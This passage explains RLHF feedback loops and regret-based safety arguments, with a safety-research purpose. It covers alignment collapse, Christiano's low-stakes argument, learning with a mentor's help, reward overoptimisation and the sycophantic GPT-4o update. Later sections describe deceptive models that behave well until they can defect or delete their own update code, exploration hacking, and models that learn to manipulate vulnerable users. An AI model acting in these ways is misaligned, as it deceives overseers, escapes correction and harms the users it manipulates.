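A similar feedback loop can arise even if people's preferences never change. In iterative RLHF, the policy generates the responses that labelers compare, so it affects what the reward model learns. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) analyses this loop as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds.

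Let w be the reward model's weights and J(π, w) the reward under those weights minus the KL penalty. After retraining on responses from π, the weights are w*(π). A small change in the policy's parameters then changes J in two ways:

total gradient = ∂J/∂π + (∂J/∂w)·(dw*/dπ).

The first term is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second term is the effect of the policy on the retrained reward model, and standard training leaves it out. Gauthier and colleagues call it the parameter-steering gradient. They prove that including it amounts to ordinary training with a corrected reward:

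corrected reward = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩.

The influence function I(x, y) measures how the reward model's weights would change if the training data contained slightly more of response y to prompt x. The vector g is the direction of weight change that most increases the average score of the policy's responses.

Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving out the second term can cause "alignment collapse", in which the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates and produces more of them, the reward model retrains on a narrow set of such responses, and its errors get worse. Honest labels may not correct these errors if the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. In the paper's small simulations, collapse was most likely with such a model, and a larger reward model could substantially improve ordinary training.

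The exact correction has a drawback that gets too little weight in the argument. It increases the score after retraining, whether or not the increase is deserved. A policy that followed it perfectly could benefit from responses that train the reward model to give scores that are too high.

The version that Gauthier and colleagues use in practice is safer in this respect. It considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. If U is the response's true value and the reward model minimizes squared error, the correction is

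−(r − U)·‖∇r‖²,

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the reward model's weights. The correction lowers the scores of overrated responses and raises those of underrated ones. For example, suppose one response has a score of 5 but a true value of 3, and another has a score and true value of 4.5. If the correction removes half of each error, the first response's score falls to 4, and the policy prefers the second.

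This "relaxed" correction requires the true value, which a developer doesn't have. A "lookahead" correction estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the correction treats the response as still overrated.

### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues tested both corrections on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. Another copy of Llama-3.2-1B, with fixed weights, replaced the human labelers. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Standard training used the reward model's score, and the other two methods added a correction to it.

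A larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared the trained models' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed correction against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead correction against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

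The relaxed correction has the clearest advantage, but unlike standard training, it also uses the substitute labeler when selecting responses. Some of its advantage may come from that extra information rather than from anticipating how the reward model will change. The lookahead correction is a fairer comparison, but the evidence for it is weak. Its p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057.

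The reward model may also have made collapse more likely than usual, because only its final layer was trained. The theory assumes that retraining has a single best solution and that the reward model reaches it, which is generally untrue of large neural networks. The comparisons are between trained models, so they don't show whether standard training made the original model worse.

This analysis assumes that human preferences are fixed, so anticipating future feedback can only help the policy avoid the reward model's mistakes. If preferences also respond to the policy, a policy that anticipates feedback has a reason to change the preferences of the people who give it. Scores may fall after retraining because labelers have exposed an error, and they may rise because the answers have improved or because users have learned to like flattery.

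## Whether low regret makes a system safe

The main argument that low regret can keep an AI system safe comes from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF. In 2021 he argued that alignment becomes much easier if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. A model may behave badly for a while whenever its circumstances change, but the total harm stays small if feedback is good and retraining is frequent. Christiano assumes low stakes so that researchers can study one part of alignment on its own, and he doesn't claim that every use of AI has low stakes.

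### The low-stakes argument

The argument has four premises:

1. No small set of decisions matters much. In particular, the model can't quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources from people.
2. The developer keeps retraining the model on the situations it currently meets.
3. The feedback rewards what people really want.
4. Training finds a model that does well on that feedback.

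Developers usually have to worry that a model will fail in situations unlike its training data. Under these premises, they can wait for a new situation to arise, accept some mistakes, and train the model on it.

For the formal version, let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the model gives output y in round t and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let y_t be the model's actual output and y*_t the aligned model's. Giving y_t and being aligned from then on is the same as being aligned from round t + 1, so U_t(y_t) equals U_(t+1)(y*_(t+1)) on average. When we add up the differences between the aligned and actual outputs, the terms in between cancel:

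Σ (U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)) = U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T), with the sum running from t = 1 to T.

The right side is everything lost by using this model instead of an aligned one from the start. The left side is a regret, which gradient descent keeps to order ρ√T if the losses are convex and the aligned model is fixed. Here ρ is the largest difference that a single output can make to U_t. If retraining takes k rounds, Christiano's target is ρk√T.

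This regret also counts how people react to the model, which static regret ignores. In the earlier example, flattering a user whose last answer was also flattering raises the current rating by 0.1 but lowers the rating of the next candid answer from 0.9 to 0.5, so U_t is 0.3 higher for candour. But the developer has to score each output by its long-term consequences. Nobody can compute these exactly, so Christiano settles for a model that does as well as an aligned one in expectation.

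A fixed aligned model is a suitable benchmark when the prompts change, because one policy can respond well to all of them. If people's wishes change, the benchmark has to change too, and the regret bound requires a limit on the amount of change.

The bound takes a long time to become useful at the rate developers actually retrain. If a developer retrains weekly, a week's replies count as one decision, because the model can't learn from Monday's replies in time to improve Friday's. After a year, T is 52 and √T is about 7.2, so even ignoring constant factors, the bound allows a loss equal to about seven weeks of the worst possible behaviour. Retraining every five hours, as Cursor does, would cut this to about nine days.

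*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. To keep the stakes low, one copy of the system only answers questions and cannot run code. Another copy runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a report, after which the developers reset the data centre. The feedback comes from debates in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human judges them. Debate training is supposed to limit the share of bad outputs, and continued training during deployment to keep that share from rising.

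Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind. They also exclude questions that involve value judgements, partly because they expect human judges to be less biased on the questions that remain. That makes their premise about feedback more plausible, but it leaves out many of the questions for which developers use RLHF.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Over a million rounds, a regret bound of √T permits 1,000 errors of the largest possible size. That may be acceptable if the worst error is a clumsy email, but not if it is a fatal dose of medicine. The bound also does not limit when the errors happen, so all 1,000 could come in a row.

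*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the sum of payoffs with a product. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet, so the product over all rounds is the probability of avoiding one altogether. Suppose a learner makes 1,000 errors in a million rounds, and each error has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The learner's average payoff is 0.99999, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

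The learner may ask a mentor what to do, because it would have no hope of avoiding catastrophe if it could discover danger only by trying things. When it asks, it sees the mentor's action but never the payoff. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows, while the learner asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds. Regret can fall as T grows because the learner knows T in advance and can be more careful when there are more rounds.

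The learner also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x lowers the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L.

Even with that assumption, a learner that asks for help in a vanishing share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof uses random inputs between 0 and 1 and divides this range into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe throughout, while the other is safe at the edges but slightly dangerous in the middle. The learner can't use advice about one section to judge another, so it has to guess in every section where it hasn't asked.

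With a million rounds, 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong guess has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. A learner that asks the mentor 1,000 times still guesses in at least nine tenths of the sections. It is wrong about half the time, so it makes at least 450,000 wrong choices. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

The result changes if the learner knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in the ordinary online setting. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm with two parts:

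- It runs exponential weights over the policies in the class, updating them on a small random sample of rounds in which it asks the mentor.
- Before acting, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it now proposes. If there is none, it asks for help.

The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and asking for help in unfamiliar situations limits the loss from each one. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the system asks for help go to zero.

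Regret falls very slowly when situations have many features. With n features and T rounds, regret falls like T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms and other factors. Over a million rounds with one feature, these formulas give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. With ten features, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the learner asks in most rounds and still has little protection.

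### Irreversible choices that also affect reward

A useful system must do more than avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to Markov decision processes in which some actions have permanent effects and nobody resets the learner. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward.

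Static regret would not reveal a wrong choice here, because every action in Hell is equally bad. The 2025 paper instead defines regret by comparing separate runs of the mentor and the learner from the same starting state. If the mentor reaches Heaven, where the reward is 1 per step, and the learner reaches Hell, where it is 0, the regret over T steps is T − 1.

The proof splits the regret in two by adding and subtracting the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's situations. One part comes from reaching worse situations than the mentor does, and the other from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same situations. The learner never observes payoffs, so its guarantee against catastrophe holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. The payoff can therefore stand for the chance of moving to any group of situations, which limits how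 far the learner's path can depart from the mentor's. If the total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most R, the regret in reward is at most (T + 1)·R. R goes to zero as T grows, so the regret in reward grows more slowly than T.

The rate is again weak. The bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))·log T, which Plaut and colleagues call "only barely sublinear" for large n. With ten features (n = 10) and every other constant set to one, it falls below T only after about 10^44 rounds. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could help considerably. The algorithm also needs exact distances between situations, which amounts to perfect detection of unfamiliar inputs. No one has such a detector for language models.

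A mentor also has to supply more than an RLHF labeler does. The mentor demonstrates an action, and the guarantee depends on how good that action is. A labeler only picks the better of two responses, which doesn't show whether both are dangerous.

### Labels that differ from what people want

Even when every mistake is reversible, a learner can only have low regret on the feedback it receives. Suppose the reward behind the labels differs from what people really want by at most ε for every response. Then

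regret on what people want ≤ regret on the labels + 2εT.

The last term grows in proportion to T however well the learner does. If a plain answer is 0.05 better for people, but hurried labelers rate the flattering answer 0.05 higher, a learner that always flatters has no regret on the labels. Over a million rounds, its regret on what people want is 50,000. Collecting more labels of the same kind only makes the learner more certain to flatter.

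Christiano points out that even when each decision has low stakes, things can go badly wrong through thousands of small steps, none alarming by itself, if people cannot understand what AI systems are doing.

Training also tends to favor the responses that the reward model overrates most. Suppose 16 responses are equally good and a reward model scores each with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 0.5. The response with the highest score is overrated by 0.88 on average. As training continues, the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

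In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested whether further rounds of feedback stop overoptimisation. To know the true reward, they replaced human labelers with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the gold model's labels had 70 million or 160 million. Each of the four rounds used new comparisons on 1,000 instructions and 6,000 steps of policy training with a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001). They ran nearly every setup eight times and scored the policies on 2,000 held-out instructions.

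In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at large divergences. The gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth in every setup. The results also depended on three design choices.

| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
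|---|---|---|
| Data for the reward model | The newest comparisons, a sample of fixed size from all rounds, or everything so far | Using everything worked best, most clearly at divergences of 50 to 200 |
| Reward for the policy | The newest reward model, the average or minimum of all of them, or one model with averaged weights | Small reward models gave similar results; with larger ones, the average and the minimum improved most |
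| Starting policy | The original model, the latest one, or a mixture | The original was most reliable; policies that continued from the latest did not recover from early overoptimization |

Policies that continued from the latest model had average gold scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Averages also understated the problem in the better setups, because even when the two reward models' mean scores had moved closer together, their score distributions separated again at large divergences.

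The advantage of keeping all the data probably depends on the gold model's fixed preferences, which made old labels as valid as new ones. When human labelers' preferences drift, a developer has good reason to discount old comparisons, as NS-DPO does. But a reward model with less data is easier to exploit, so following a change quickly may increase overoptimization.

The experiments also assume the labels are correct. The gold model both supplied the labels and defined the true reward, so the only errors were in the reward models, and more data could reduce them.

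### The GPT‑4o update

Most measurements of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025 looked good before its release. According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each seemed beneficial on their own, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

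OpenAI's standard behaviour evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and decided to trust the users' response. The A/B tests relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were likely to have the same faults as the new reward.

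The low-stakes argument fits part of what happened next. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. Fast correction limited the harm, but more training on the same rewards would not have corrected the behaviour. People had to decide that it was wrong and withdraw the update.

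A few days can still matter when a release reaches as many people as ChatGPT did, with 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement. The company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would count harms that users notice only later, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them. In its detailed account, OpenAI also commits to a safer change, which is to block a release over problems such as deception even when the A/B tests look good.

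### Models that behave well until they can defect

The bounds also make assumptions about the learner. The √T bound for gradient descent requires convex losses. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so this bound doesn't cover language models. Most RLHF bounds assume that the true reward belongs to the class of reward functions the learner fits.

Christiano acknowledges this gap but expects something similar to hold in practice. If training can't find the best possible network, this should hold back aligned and misaligned models alike, so he would compare the learner with the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than a misaligned one. One objection is that the best model training can find may be worse than the people or software the learner would replace, in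 which case low regret against that model would be no reason to deploy the learner.

Even a valid regret bound cannot rule out a model that behaves well only until it has a good opportunity to do harm. Suppose a model gives the ideal response for 999,999 rounds, exactly as an aligned model would, then does as much damage as it can in the last round. With losses between 0 and 1, its regret is at most 1, far below the 1,000 that a √T bound allows.

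Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, introduced the term mesa-optimization for cases where a trained model is itself an optimizer. Such a model may pursue an objective that differs from the one its developers trained it on. If it also predicts that training could change this objective, it may behave well to protect it.

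Evan Hubinger has argued that online training doesn't make deceptive models less likely. Choosing an action in round t of online training is equivalent to training on all the earlier rounds and then deploying the result, so whatever leads ordinary training to produce a deceptive model can also do so in online training. Online training may even be more dangerous, because developers usually isolate a model during ordinary training, while an online learner acts in the world throughout. The next update can correct a model that has defected, but by definition it can't repair a catastrophe.

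One reply is that continued training may at least make it harder for a deceptive model to defect, since training changes the model whenever its performance slips. Hubinger agrees, and thinks an early defection that people can recover from would be a useful warning. But a model might be able to escape correction without causing a disaster. It could behave well until it gets access to its own code, then delete the part that applies the updates.

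Another reply is that the danger comes from the feedback. Hubinger accepts that if the developer could find, before every decision, the best possible policy for all the data so far, and that policy were deceptive, the fault would lie in the objective. But real training changes a network in small steps from its current state, so it can produce a deceptive model even if the best policy is harmless.

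None of this refutes Christiano's conclusion where his premises hold. If no decision can cause a loss greater than ρ, neither can a single defection, and the model is retrained afterward. The disagreement is over whether the stakes stay low once a model is capable enough to disable its own oversight. A developer who has verified that the stakes are low for one model can't assume the same for a more capable successor.

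A model could also undermine the learning itself by not trying certain high-reward strategies, so that training won't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this "exploration hacking". Bandit algorithms' guarantees depend on exploring in a prescribed way, and a model that chooses what to explore may not comply. The safety case therefore requires evidence that the model isn't forgoing much reward, a condition that is easier to define than scheming. Nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably, but one idea is to draw many responses from a trusted model and use the best of them to estimate what the other model should have been able to discover.

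Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal consider whether hidden misalignment could accumulate when developers keep modifying a system and remove only the misalignment that their tests detect. In a simulated population of 10,000 AI agents, the share of aligned agents fell only logarithmically with the number of selection steps, because selection also removed the agents that drifted fastest. When few of the initial agents were slow to drift, much more misalignment built up before the process slowed down.

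Clymer and colleagues ran small experiments on real models, but the results were inconclusive. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced little drift. In GPT‑4o mini, misalignment rose and then fell. They guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or unimportant in practice, though they think it deserves more testing.

### Who bears the errors

Regret adds up the losses of everyone who uses a model, so a low total can include very high losses for a few people. A model with a regret of 1,000 over a million conversations can fail completely in every conversation with a group that accounts for 0.1% of them, as long as everyone else gets ideal answers. If the group's share stays the same, a √T bound rules out complete failure only after more than a million conversations. For a kind of prompt that comes up once in a million conversations, such as a rare medical emergency, the bound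 rules it out only after more than a trillion.

The benchmark can have the same fault. Suppose a developer must choose one of two styles as the default for all users. Nine tenths of them prefer the first style by 0.1, but it harms the rest by 0.8. The first style is better by 0.01 on average, so a model that always uses it has no regret. OpenAI conceded after the GPT‑4o rollback that a single default cannot suit everyone, and said it would let users choose among several personalities.

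A developer can instead measure regret separately for each group. With 100 groups of equal size and a separate learner for each, the bound on total regret over a million conversations rises from 1,000 to 10,000, because each learner has only a hundredth of the data. But each group's regret is then at most about 100 over its 10,000 conversations.

Measuring regret separately for each group works only if the developer can identify the groups and the people harmed give low ratings. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were vulnerable to manipulation. Even when only 2% were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others appropriately. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, two with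 vulnerable users. Those users also gave manipulative responses good ratings, so regret would have looked low even if the developer had measured it separately for them.
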